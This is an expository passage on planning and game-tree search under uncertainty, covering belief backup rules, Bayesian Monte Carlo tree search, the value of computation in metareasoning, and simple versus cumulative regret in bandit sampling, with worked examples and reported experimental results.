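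The program backs up the distributions by multiplying cumulative probabilities. If the estimates for two moves have independent chances of 0.7 and 0.5 of ending up below some level, the higher estimate ends up below it with probability 0.35. Baum and Smith stored each distribution as a set of spikes, so the program could do this exactly, in time proportional to the number of spikes. At the root, the program takes the move with the highest mean, because it has to make that choice with the information it has now.

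The independence assumption was significantly wrong in the games Baum and Smith tested, which included Othello, Kalah and Warri. Their backup rule still played significantly better than minimax or the product rule when both sides searched the same tree, which is good evidence for the rule itself. The complete program also beat a highly ranked alpha-beta Othello program that had considerably more time, and it performed well against the three top programs on the Internet Othello Server. Those matches also tested its method of choosing what to search, so they do not show how much the distributions contributed on their own.

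### Backing up beliefs about cost

The same question arises in route planning, where an agent with limited computation will usually achieve a cost, f@, that is higher than the cost of the best solution, f\*.

A small example shows the difference. A state p has two successors, and the remaining cost through each is independently 10 or 20, with equal probability. The best route through p costs 10 unless both successors cost 20, so f\* averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5. An agent that has to choose a successor without learning more will incur an average cost of 15. If further search has an even chance of revealing both costs in time, the average is 13.75. So f@ depends on how far the agent will be able to look ahead later, which states it will explore and how it will back up their values. Switching to a different backup rule may therefore change the quantity the agent is trying to estimate.

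Mitchell and colleagues compared several backup rules, which differ mainly in their assumptions about what the agent will learn before its next choice. In the table, c is a successor of p, and f̂(c) is the expected cost of c.

| Rule | What the parent p receives | Correct if the agent will learn | Mean at p in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman | f̂(p) = min f̂(c) | nothing new | 15 |
| Nancy | the whole belief of the successor with the lowest mean | nothing new | 15 |
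| Cserna | the distribution of the minimum: P(f@(p) > x) = ∏ P(f@(c) > x) | the true cost of every successor | 12.5 |
| k-best | the Cserna result where any of the k best frontier states meet, and the Nancy result elsewhere | the true costs of the k best states | 15 if k = 1, 12.5 if k = 2 |

The Bellman rule, named after Richard Bellman for his work on dynamic programming, passes up only a number. The Nancy rule passes up a full distribution whose mean is that same number, so both rules lead to the same action if they start from the same estimates. The full distribution helps the agent decide which states to explore next. Both rules are correct when the agent's belief about the value of the best frontier state does not overlap with its beliefs about the others, because new information could not change its choice.

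The Cserna rule comes from 2017 work by Bence Cserna, Wheeler Ruml and Jeremy Frank. It solves the small tree of Pemberton and Korf, where the agent will see all the remaining costs after its first move. The formula requires the successors' costs to be independent. Taking minimums level by level gives the same result as taking one minimum over all the frontier states below an action. An agent that uses the rule throughout the tree therefore acts as if it will know the true cost of each of those states in time to head for the best one.

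The rule therefore favours states with many successors. With three successors in the example above, the chance that at least one costs 10 rises to 7/8, and the mean falls to 11.25. Mitchell notes in his 2018 thesis that Fabian Spaniol found this preference that year. It is justified if the agent will find out which successor is best. Otherwise, the rule favours a state for having options that the agent will not be able to tell apart.

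The k-best rule generalises the method Pemberton proposed in 1995 for random trees. Increasing k moves it gradually from Nancy to Cserna, and each action needs at most k − 1 of the computationally intensive Cserna calculations. But k fixes how many states the agent will know exactly, whereas in practice it may learn a little about many states.

### How the backup rules performed

To use these rules, an agent needs a belief at every frontier state. Mitchell and colleagues mostly used a normal distribution with mean f̂ and standard deviation (f̂ − f)/2, where f is the optimistic lower bound. They cut it off at f on the low side and at three standard deviations above the mean. A state with an f of 17 and an f̂ of 19.4 gets a standard deviation of 1.2, so its possible costs run from 17 to 23. The standard deviation is proportional to the estimated distance from the goal because the correction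 f̂ − f is too. This method does not shrink f̂ towards a prior.

The first experiment used 30,000 random trees in which every state had two successors and each edge had a random cost between 0 and 1. The trees were ten levels deep, and the agent could see the first nine. After its first move, it saw the last level and took the best remaining path. The Cserna rule is correct for this situation, and with accurate beliefs it gave the lowest average cost. With normal beliefs it did only slightly worse. The k-best results approached those of Cserna as k increased.

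However, the gains were tiny. The other rules' solutions cost at most about 0.002 more on average, while most solutions cost between 1 and 4. With only one level unknown, the nine levels of known costs determine most of the total, so a better backup rule can improve little.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary real-time search, where the agent makes most of its decisions far from the goal. Mitchell and colleagues used 1,000 trees of depth 100 and let the agent look 3, 7 or 10 levels ahead. The Cserna rule with normal beliefs now did very badly, adding up to several units to route costs of around 23. Minimin, Bellman and Nancy all performed the same because every frontier state was at the same depth, so the correction from f to f̂ added the same amount to each and left their order unchanged.

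This changed when the agent explored with A\*, which leaves frontier states at different depths. The heuristic in these trees is always zero, so minimin compared the costs of short and long paths without accounting for the remaining distance, and it performed very poorly. Bellman and Nancy accounted for that distance and did well. The results were similar on Korf's 100 random 15-tile puzzles, where Bellman and Nancy beat minimin, and Cserna performed poorly.

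Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the Cserna rule fails because the agent does not learn the true cost of every successor before it chooses. When 90 levels remain, the next lookahead reveals only a few of them. The agent is then closer to one that learns nothing new, which is the case where Bellman and Nancy are correct. Baum's analysis of games also supports the simpler rule when the agent will do little more search before choosing.

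The width of the beliefs probably made matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues also tried Cserna with beliefs suited to a tree with only one unknown level. These beliefs were wrong for the trees of depth 100, yet with fixed-depth lookahead Cserna did much better with them than with normal beliefs. For a state with 97 steps to go, the formula for the normal beliefs gives a standard deviation of about 11 to 14, but the known costs of states three levels down differ by at most 3. Each frontier state then has almost the same chance of having the lowest cost, so the rule ranks actions by roughly the average of their frontier states.

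For example, suppose one action leads to four frontier states with known costs of 0.6, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.0, and another leads to four states that all cost 1.3. The remaining 97 steps cost about the same on average from any of these states, so the agent should take the first action and head for the state that costs 0.6. With very wide beliefs, the Cserna rule prefers the second action because its states cost 1.3 on average, compared with 1.45 for the first. The one-level beliefs are much narrower, so most of the weight stays on the best state. A distribution over what the agent's estimates will be at its next choice, as in Baum and Smith's program, would also be narrower than one over true costs, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test this.

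The results support using f̂ instead of f much more strongly than they support keeping distributions for the final choice, because choosing actions with Bellman backups, which use only single numbers, worked as well as choosing them with Nancy backups.

### Bayesian Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a position by playing many trial games from it with partly random moves and recording who wins. It brought rapid progress in computer Go, where programmers had struggled to write a good scoring formula. The most common version, UCT, values a position at the average result of the trials that passed through it. It directs new trials to positions where this average plus a bonus is high, and the bonus is larger for positions it has tried less often.

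An average of trial results can be a poor estimate of a position's value to a player who will choose well. If one move wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%, the position is worth 0.9, but early trials split evenly between the two moves will average about 0.5. In UCT, the average approaches 0.9 only as the algorithm gives more of its trials to the better move.

Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (*Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2012) kept a distribution for each position instead. Each frontier position starts with a prior. For games that end in a win or a loss, this can be a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which act like α earlier wins and β earlier losses. After W wins and L losses in the trials, the posterior mean is (α + W)/(α + β + W + L). If α and β are both 1, every winning rate is equally likely at the start, and three wins in three trials give a mean of 4/5,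 whereas the plain average is 1. The prior again shrinks the estimate, and its effect fades as the trials accumulate.

The program passes these beliefs up the tree by taking the distribution of the maximum where the player moves and of the minimum where the opponent moves, as the Cserna rule does for costs. Doing this exactly is slow, so Tesauro and colleagues approximated each result with a normal distribution, using formulas from 1961. For two normal beliefs with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the mean of the maximum is

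μ₁Φ(a) + μ₂Φ(−a) + sφ(a), where s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ and a = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s.

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For actions A and B, with posterior means of 9.8 and 9.3 and no correlation, s is 2, a is 0.25 and the formula gives about 10.37. A position where the agent will choose between A and B is worth about 10.37 if the agent will know their true values before choosing, and 9.8 if it will learn nothing more.

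The version that did best also used the posterior to decide where to run the next trial. It replaced the average with the posterior mean and based the bonus on the posterior standard deviation. Tesauro and colleagues tested it on artificial game trees in which each final position pays 1 with a fixed, hidden probability and 0 otherwise. They counted the trials each method needed before its chosen move was on average within 0.01 of the best. They always gave the Bayesian program a uniform prior, which was correct for half of the tests but wrong for the other half, where the hidden probabilities were clustered around 0.5.

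| Levels and moves per position | UCT, uniform payoffs | Bayesian, correct prior | UCT, clustered payoffs | Bayesian, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels, 5 moves | 480 | 290 | 1,990 | 1,240 |
| 2 levels, 20 moves | 13,390 | 3,090 | 49,210 | 15,650 |
| 4 levels, 5 moves | 7,330 | 2,670 | 25,170 | 11,720 |
| 5 levels, 5 moves | over 1,000,000 | 8,330 | 78,890 | 33,900 |

The Bayesian version needed fewer trials even with the wrong prior, and its advantage generally grew with the size of the tree. The advantage was greatest in trees where the number of moves varied between positions, a variation UCT ignores when it averages results. In the smallest trees, the Bayesian estimates of the available moves were three to five times as accurate as UCT's averages. Better estimates only partly explain the improvement. When Tesauro and colleagues used UCT to choose the trials and the Bayesian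 estimates only to choose the final move, the program did substantially worse than the full Bayesian version.

The Bayesian program saves time only when each trial takes long enough. In the trees with two levels and 20 moves, where the trials themselves took almost no time, UCT ran 59,600 trials per second and the Bayesian program ran 7,300. At those speeds, UCT reaches the target error in about 0.22 seconds and the Bayesian program in about 0.42. If each trial takes an extra 0.1 milliseconds, as was typical for Go on a small board, UCT needs about 1.6 seconds and the Bayesian program about 0.7.

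These results are consistent with the poor performance of the Cserna rule, even though the two methods use the same kind of formula. In the artificial game trees, the frontier positions were the actual ends of the game. Tesauro and colleagues wanted each position's value under perfect play, and the distribution of the maximum or minimum is correct for that purpose. They also proved that the beliefs eventually settle on these values as long as the program keeps sampling every final position. A planner far from its goal, however, has to estimate what it will achieve with limited search, and most of the problem still lies beyond its frontier.

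The payoffs in the artificial trees were also independent, unlike those in real games. In Go, two moves from the same position leave most of the board identical, so a program that overrates one probably overrates the other. This correlation reduces the benefit of having a choice. In the two-action example, a correlation of 0.5 between the beliefs lowers the mean of the maximum from 10.37 to about 10.20. The normal approximation can handle correlations if they are known, but Tesauro and colleagues knew of no automatic way to estimate them for a given position. When they tried crude substitutes in Go, such as a single correlation for the whole game, the Bayesian method showed no advantage over UCT.

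## Spending computation where it lowers expected regret

An agent that keeps a belief about each action can use those beliefs to estimate the value of a further computation. In 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory for valuing information by how much it should improve the decision that follows. Hay and colleagues credit James Matheson with applying this idea to calculation in 1968. That same year, Good independently proposed that a chess program could use it to control its search.

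Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into several working programs and a general theory, which they set out in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Liu (1999), summarising a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, says a computation is not worth running if the time it takes outweighs its benefit or if it cannot make a difference. As an example of the second case, a chess player with only one legal move may learn a great deal about the position by analysing that move, but will make it anyway.

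### Calculating the value of a computation

Suppose a computation will change the agent's estimate of one action. The agent can't predict whether the estimate will rise or fall, but with normal beliefs it can predict how far the estimate is likely to move. The change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation s, where s² is the variance that the computation will remove from the belief. If the current means of the two best actions differ by d, and the computation concerns one of these two, it improves the expected value of the final choice by

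s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s),

where φ and Φ are again the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The value rises with s and falls with d, because a large change is more likely to reverse the agent's preference and a large gap makes a reversal less likely.

After shrinkage, action A has a posterior mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. Action B has a posterior mean of 9.3 and a standard deviation of 1.79. The gap d between the means is 0.5.

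| Computation | s | Value before costs | Expected regret left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: choose A now | – | 0 | 0.57 |
| Learn A exactly | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Learn B exactly | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Learn both exactly | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Search B once more, reducing its variance from 3.2 to 2.4 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The agent should examine B, even though it would choose A if it had to act now. Learning B exactly removes most of the expected regret. Even the partial search in the last row is worth as much as learning A exactly, because both reduce the variance by 0.8. The values of learning A and learning B add up to more than 0.57, because the agent gains less from learning one once it knows the other.

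If time spent computing reduced the agent's reward, the agent would learn B exactly only if doing so reduced the reward by less than 0.49. This choice also depends on the gap between the actions' estimated values. If B's posterior mean were 6.8 instead of 9.3, learning B exactly would be worth only about 0.03, even though B would be just as uncertain.

### The first programs

Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) applied this reasoning to games. Their algorithm, MGSS\*, runs search steps in order of estimated value, valuing each step as if it were the last before the move. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while expanding significantly fewer positions.

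Their algorithm for route planning, DTA\*, adds a stopping rule to Korf's real-time search and drops the fixed search depth. According to Prasangsit's (1999) summary of the relevant chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, DTA\* expands only states below the action that currently looks best, and stops when no further expansion is worth the time it takes. DTA\* uses lower bounds on path cost, and with a suitable heuristic, more search can raise these bounds but not lower them. Searching below another action therefore can't make that action look better, so the agent's choice can change only if the bound for the current best action rises.

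Suppose the rival has an estimated cost of 30, and the frontier states below the favourite have f values of 24, 27 and 29. All three would have to rise above 30 before the agent switched to the rival. DTA\* starts with the state least likely to do so, which is usually the one with the lowest f, here 24. If that state stays below 30, the agent can stop without expanding the other two. DTA\* therefore explores in much the same order as A\*, and its main contribution is deciding when to stop.

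An agent may instead use expected costs, which can rise or fall with more search. A drop in a rival action's expected cost can then change the choice too, so the rival may be the better one to examine, as B is in the example.

Later work refined what counts as one computation and how often the agent should reconsider. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, noted that programs that always generate all of a state's successors together miss chances to stop partway. He derived a formula for the expected value of a state when only k of its n successors have been evaluated. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml (2015), in *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, revisited the decision of when to keep thinking, which DTA\* had addressed, but used f̂ instead of f to choose what to expand. They also studied how many steps of a partial plan an agent should carry out before searching again.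 When the agent considered both decisions carefully, it reached a goal in less total time in several benchmark problems.

### How long an optimal agent would think

To value a computation properly, an agent has to consider what it might compute afterwards. Hay and colleagues therefore treat the whole series of choices between computing and stopping as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions with uncertain results.

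In this model, the expected number of computations under an optimal policy is at most the current expected regret divided by c, the utility lost per computation. This is because computation can't gain more than the current expected regret, and an optimal policy does at least as well as stopping now, so the expected utility it loses to computing can't exceed that regret. In the two-action example, if c is 0.01, an optimal policy runs at most 57 computations on average.

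In a particular case, the agent may run many more simulations. Suppose one action is known to win half the time, and another wins with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely at first. Each simulated win doubles the odds that the second action's probability is 2/3, and each loss halves them, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. If simulations take little enough time, the agent should continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Starting from 0, the next two results cancel out with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which returns the difference to 0. This can happen any number of times, so the agent may spend more time on the decision than the decision was worth. The agent is still right to continue each time, because it cannot recover the time spent on earlier simulations.

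### Why the single-step rule stops too early

Solving this decision process exactly is usually intractable. MGSS\* uses the simplest approximation, the myopic rule, which values each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards.

The myopic rule can stop too early. Suppose one action is known to win 70% of the time and another has an unknown winning rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second action's expected winning rate is 50%. One simulated win would raise it to 2/3, which is below 70%, so no single simulation can change the choice. The myopic rule therefore gives simulation a value of zero and stops. But two wins in a row would raise the expected rate to 75%, and this happens with probability 1/3. An agent that runs one simulation, and a second only if the first is a win, improves its expected winning rate by 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017. If the time each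 simulation takes is equivalent to losing 0.005 of winning rate, the plan loses 0.0075 on average, so it is worth carrying out.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule runs a computation, an optimal policy would also continue, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also used the rule to limit the search for an optimal policy. In a problem like this one, where the known action wins with probability λ, an optimal policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ = 0.7 and c = 0.005, the limit is 39, so a program can compute an optimal policy by working backwards from the last possible simulation.

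Their blinkered rule uses this result to look further ahead. For each action, it assumes that the agent can run any number of further computations, but only on that action, and it compares the action with the current value of the best alternative. A decision among 25 actions becomes 25 smaller problems, each with one uncertain action and one whose value is known. The rule's estimate always lies between the myopic value and the true value of continuing optimally. In the example above, it equals the true value because only one action is uncertain. However, the rule requires each computation to give information about only one action. According to *Learning to select computations*, it is also much slower than the myopic rule and doesn't apply directly to planning a sequence of actions.

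*Learning to select computations* avoids solving even these smaller problems. The true value of a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information, which is the current expected regret. The method therefore estimates it as a weighted average of such quantities, minus a multiple of the penalty for computing. A program learns the weights by trying different ones on practice problems. In one test, an agent could collect up to 29 pieces of evidence, each with a penalty, before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the optimal score at every penalty level. It did 20% better than the myopic rule on average over the penalty levels where more than one observation was worthwhile.

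In a regression on the same task, the best weights changed with the cost of evidence. At the lowest cost, 0.001, the value of perfect information had a weight of 0.76 and the myopic value 0.46. At a cost of 0.1, the myopic value alone explained the true value completely. At that cost, the agent will rarely run more than one step, so the single-step assumption is nearly correct.

### Why one score per action is not enough

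In 1979, John Gittins proved that for a broad class of bandit problems, an optimal policy is to score each action using only its own results and always choose the action with the highest score. Hay and colleagues showed with a small example that this result does not carry over to choosing computations.

Action 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. Action 3 has a known value. The agent can learn the exact value of action 1 or action 2 at a cost of 0.2 each, and it may go on to learn the other. Working through the possibilities gives these expected returns:

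| Known value of action 3 | Stop now | Examine action 1 first | Examine action 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Changing the value of action 3 reverses the order in which the agent should examine the other two. If action 3 is worth 0, it is useless as a fallback, and the agent's main chance of improving on action 2 is that action 1 is worth 1.5. If action 3 is worth 1, the agent can switch to it when action 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25, so checking action 2 becomes more valuable. A score for action 1 that ignores action 3 cannot reflect this change.

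### Tests with 25 actions and in Go

Hay and colleagues compared several rules on problems with 25 actions, each with a random winning rate. When each simulation carried a penalty, the blinkered rule had the lowest total of regret and penalties, by a significant margin. The myopic rule stopped benefiting from lower penalties because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice. UCB1, the bandit rule on which UCT is based, chose simulations less well even with a good stopping rule.

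These rules need a prior, and Hay and colleagues had none for Go. They derived an upper limit on the value of further simulations that holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, then used the limit as though it were the value itself. If the leading action has an average result of x̄ and another action has an average of x̄ᵢ after nᵢ simulations, the limit for N more simulations of the second action is

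(2N(1 − x̄)/nᵢ) exp(−1.37(x̄ − x̄ᵢ)²nᵢ).

For example, suppose the leader averages 0.6 and two rivals each average 0.5, one after 20 simulations and the other after 100. The limit per simulation is about 0.030 for the first rival and 0.002 for the second, so the program simulates the first. A separate formula covers the leader, whose results matter only if they could bring its average below that of the second-best action. On the 25-action problems with fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, this method always did considerably better than UCB1.

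For the Go test, Hay and colleagues modified the UCT engine of Pachi, a strong Go program. The new version used the value limits only to choose which available move to simulate next. Deeper in the tree, it used ordinary UCT, because simulations there help estimate a position's value rather than make the final choice, and the researchers had no better rule for that purpose. The program also stopped early when, based on the limits, further simulations seemed unlikely to achieve much, and it saved the unused simulations for later moves.

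On a 9×9 board, the modified program won 64% of its games against the UCT version at 10,000 simulations per move. Hay and colleagues played 1,000 games per setting, so the advantage is far too large to be chance. However, they tried several stopping thresholds, and 64% was the highest winning rate they reported. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations added little to later decisions when there were many. The result supports the combination of choosing simulations, stopping early and saving unused simulations for later moves, but it does not show how much the choice of simulations contributed by itself. Hay and colleagues also used Pachi's UCT engine rather than its strongest one, to avoid obscuring the effects they wanted to measure.

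### Nancy's lookahead

Nancy applies the same principle to real-time route planning with a fixed number of expansions. For each decision, the algorithm does the following:

1. **Set up.** It expands the agent's current state to find the available actions and keeps a separate list of frontier states for each, ordered by f̂.
2. **Find the current choice.** Each action takes its belief from its frontier state with the lowest f̂. The action with the lowest expected cost is the current choice.
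3. **Predict.** For each action in turn, the algorithm predicts how one more expansion would change its belief, leaves the other beliefs as they are, and calculates the expected regret of keeping the current choice.
4. **Expand.** It expands the best frontier state under the action for which this predicted regret is lowest.
5. **Repeat or act.** It returns to step 2 until it has used all its expansions or selected a goal state, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

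Mitchell and colleagues considered two other criteria for step 3. One was confidence, the probability that the current choice is the best. Confidence doesn't depend on the size of possible mistakes, so an expansion that rules out a 10% chance of losing 1 counts as much as one that rules out a 10% chance of losing 50. The other was the gap between the expected costs of the two best actions, which doesn't account for uncertainty.

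The program calculates expected regret by going through every pair of possible costs for the current choice and an alternative. For actions A and B, the pseudocode from Fickert and colleagues gives 0.57. The conditional formula from Mitchell and colleagues would give about 1.43, because it averages only over the cases where B is better, which occur 40% of the time.

### Predicting what an expansion will reveal

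Step 3 simplifies the calculation by assuming that expanding a state will leave the expected cost of the action above it unchanged and only reduce the variance. The expected cost will probably change, but the direction can't be predicted. Fickert and colleagues acknowledge that Nancy should therefore consider a range of possible new beliefs.

Mitchell and colleagues reduce the variance by a fraction dₛ/d(n), capped at 1. Here d(n) is the estimated distance to the goal, and dₛ is the average number of other states that the search generates between generating a state and expanding it. If dₛ is 3 and d(n) is 12, the variance falls by a quarter.

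In the two-action example, the shortcut predicts an expected regret of 0.16 after the agent learns B exactly, but the true expectation is 0.08. The shortcut assumes that B will be worth exactly 9.3, its current mean. That is close to A's mean of 9.8, so the agent would remain quite unsure which action was better. B will usually be further from A's mean. If B is worth 12, the agent will switch to it with almost no regret, and if B is worth 7, it can safely keep A.

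The shortcut still picks the right computation. It predicts an expected regret of 0.49 after learning A and 0.16 after learning B, while the true figures are 0.41 and 0.08. With two independent normal beliefs, the shortcut and the exact formula always agree on which computation is best, because both favour the one that removes the most variance.

With three or more actions, Nancy can misrank which one to examine, partly because it compares actions only in pairs and adds up the results. Suppose three routes have the same expected cost. The current choice has a standard deviation of 1, and each of the two rivals has a standard deviation of 1.2. Learning a rival's exact cost would lower the expected cost of the route chosen by 0.48, and learning the current choice's exact cost would lower it by 0.40, so the agent should examine a rival. But Nancy counts the current choice's uncertainty twice,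 once in each pair. It therefore predicts a total regret of 1.02 after examining a rival and 0.96 after examining the current choice, so it examines the current choice.

### Nancy's results in 2019

Mitchell and colleagues tested Nancy's rule on random trees of depth 100 and on 15-tile puzzles. To isolate its effect, they compared it with three standard ways of exploring (breadth-first, by f and by f̂), using the same method of backing up beliefs for all four. On the random trees, Nancy's rule clearly gave the lowest costs when the agent had at least 10 expansions per decision.

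On the puzzles, Nancy did poorly with only 3 expansions per decision. With 30 or more, it found significantly shorter solutions than LSS-LRTA\*, which explores and acts by f. At 1,000 expansions, the excess over the optimal length was 65% as large for Nancy as for the version that explored in A\* order, and the difference was larger at 300 expansions. Exploring by f̂ was not clearly better than exploring by f, so the improvement came from accounting for uncertainty and not only from correcting the bias in f.

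These comparisons give every method the same number of expansions, but Nancy takes more computing time per expansion. They are therefore evidence that the rule chooses expansions well, but not that it saves time overall.

Fickert and colleagues point out that using one criterion to explore and another to act also created a new problem. An agent might step towards a promising state, then turn back because expected regret has directed its next lookahead elsewhere and the search fails to find that state again. Their version stores the best state found so far and keeps following the plan towards it until the search finds a strictly better one. They proved that, with this change, the agent always reaches a goal under essentially the same conditions as Korf's method.

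### Computation that improves later choices

Nancy and the Go program measure a computation's value by its effect on the next action. Search can also improve the agent's later choices.

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) distinguishes two values of an action. The static value is the action's value if the agent does no further computation, and the dynamic value is its value if the agent will resolve all remaining uncertainty before its later choices. The static value corresponds to what the Bellman backup rule calculates, and the dynamic value to what the Cserna backup rule calculates.

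The choice between static and dynamic values also affects which computations seem worthwhile. Suppose the agent can go left or right. Going right is worth 5. Going left leads to a second choice between x, which is worth exactly 10, and y, whose value has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. The agent can learn y's exact value before it moves.

- Under a common definition of the value of computation, learning y is worth nothing because the agent will go left whatever the result.
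- Using static values, Sezener and Dayan's definition gives it a value of 0.40. The agent will later have to choose between x and y without more computation, and it will choose y if y turns out to be worth more than 10.
- Using dynamic values, learning y now is again worth nothing, since the agent expects to learn it after going left anyway.

The common definition of a computation's value takes the updated value of the new best action and subtracts the updated value of the action that looked best before, so it counts only changes in the first action. Sezener and Dayan instead compare the best value after the computation with the best value before it. They proved that an agent using the common definition with static values may stop before it finds the best action, even with unlimited time, while an agent using their definition will eventually find it.

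This does not fully prevent stopping too early. Sezener and Dayan's program models results with normal distributions, so a single result can always be surprising enough to change a choice. But simulations that end in a win or a loss are less informative. In the earlier example with a known winning rate of 70%, their definition still gives one simulation a static value of zero.

They tested their method on trees with 128 end points, whose values the agent could sample at most 128 times in total. When nearby end points had similar values, the static version beat all the other methods, including UCT and the method of Hay and colleagues, but it was the only one that could use these similarities. When the values were unrelated, it did about as well as Tesauro and colleagues' Bayesian version of UCT, and both did better than the rest.

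In peg solitaire on a 4×4 board, the static version left the fewest pegs when the budget was small. With larger budgets, the dynamic version matched the best of the other methods. Sezener and Dayan expected the static version to do well on small budgets, because an agent that can compute little before its later choices is close to one that computes nothing. They caution that both versions are slow and may be worth using only when each simulation takes a long time.

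### Information that does not improve the decision

Some search methods choose the computation that they expect to reduce uncertainty the most. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that the expected reduction in uncertainty can be an arbitrarily bad guide to a computation's value. Suppose an agent has to guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The first is as uncertain as a coin toss, and the agent loses 1 point if it guesses wrong. Its best guess on the second has a 90% chance of being right, but it loses 100 points if that guess is wrong. Learning the first answer provides one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide on average, but reduces the expected loss by only 0.5 points. Learning the second provides about 0.47 bits on average and reduces the expected loss by 10 points.

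A computation that reveals very little about the unknown facts cannot have much value if the possible loss is bounded and depends only on those facts. Reducing uncertainty is exactly the right goal only for certain tasks, such as predicting probabilities under a logarithmic scoring rule. Tuisov shows that, for an agent that wants to minimise simple regret, the single-step value of a computation equals the knowledge gradient, a criterion from operations research that measures the expected increase in the value of the final choice.

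Tuisov also works out when a search should expand the state with the best point estimate. Suppose the search already has a complete solution of cost U, and treats each expansion as revealing the exact cost X of the best solution through a state. The expansion is worth the average of U − X, counting cases where X exceeds U as zero. If every state's estimate has the same distribution of errors, this average is highest for the state with the lowest estimate. In that case, Tuisov recovers weighted A\*, a common algorithm that ranks states by g + wh, where w is a fixed weight.

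When estimates have unequal errors, the state with the lowest estimated cost may not be the best one to examine. Suppose U is 30, one state has an expected cost of 29 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an expected cost of 31 with a standard deviation of 5. Examining the first saves 1.08 on average, while examining the second saves 1.53, because the second is much more likely to lead to a far lower-cost solution. The usual practice of expanding the state with the lowest estimate therefore relies on the errors being about equally large.

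Tuisov offers no experiments, and his theory excludes agents that act while still deliberating. Researchers have applied the value of computation to neural networks. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule for choosing and stopping computations to language models. *DeepJEPA* (2026) uses it in a planner that predicts the results of many candidate action sequences with a learned model of the world. The model can refine each prediction up to four times and continues while the predicted benefit of another refinement exceeds a threshold.

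*DeepJEPA* defines the benefit of a refinement as the improvement in the planner's expected utility, but trains the model to predict the reduction in prediction error, which is easier to measure. A refinement can therefore appear worthwhile even when the planner would reject the candidate with or without it.

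## Sampling rules with regret guarantees and no prior

The value of a computation depends on the agent's prior, and in the two-action example a slightly higher prior mean would reverse the choice. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem may have no good reason to pick one prior over another. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) lists the need for a known distribution of results among the reasons metareasoning is hard to apply to Monte Carlo tree search.

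Researchers who study bandit problems avoid choosing a prior and instead look for sampling rules that provably lead to a good final choice whatever the true values are. They still make assumptions, usually that each simulation of an action returns an independent result between 0 and 1, and that the average of many results approaches the action's true value.

### UCB1 and UCT

UCB1, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, gives each action i an upper confidence bound and simulates the action with the highest one:

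x̄ᵢ + √(c ln n / nᵢ)

Here x̄ᵢ is the action's average result so far, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has simulated it, n is the total number of simulations, and c is a constant, usually 2. After 100 simulations, one move might average 0.6 over 80 of them and another 0.5 over the other 20. Their scores are 0.94 and 1.18, so the agent simulates the second move next.

The bonus for an untried action grows only with the logarithm of n, so UCB1 returns to poor actions less and less often. If two moves have true winning rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the worse one gets roughly 880 of the first 10,000 simulations but only about 2,500 of the first million.

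UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, applies this formula at every position in a simulated game, scoring moves from the opponent's point of view on the opponent's turns.

UCT eventually finds the best move, but it may take an extremely long time. Grill, Valko and Munos (2026, first presented in 2016) point out in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* that on some problems the number of simulations UCT needs can grow faster than doubly exponentially as the required error shrinks. This happens when a narrow path to the best outcome lies inside a branch that looks poor on average. Sampling every branch evenly is much safer on such problems. Their algorithm, TrailBlazer, drops an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. On favourable problems it needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for an error of ε, the same rate as a plain average,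 so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

### Cumulative and simple regret

UCB1 also has a different goal from an agent choosing a move. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it. A company testing formulas for a skin cream cares only about the quality of the formula it finally sells.

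If μ\* is the true value of the best action, Iₜ is the action the agent simulates at step t, and J is the action it finally chooses, then

cumulative regret = Σₜ (μ\* − μ(Iₜ)), and simple regret = μ\* − μ(J).

For example, an agent might run 70, 20 and 10 simulations of three moves with winning rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Its cumulative regret is 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 5. Its simple regret is 0 if it then plays the first move and 0.1 if it plays the second. UCB1 keeps cumulative regret low, as a medical trial should. A Go program has no such reason to avoid simulating bad moves, and Bubeck and colleagues say this led them to the idea of simple regret.

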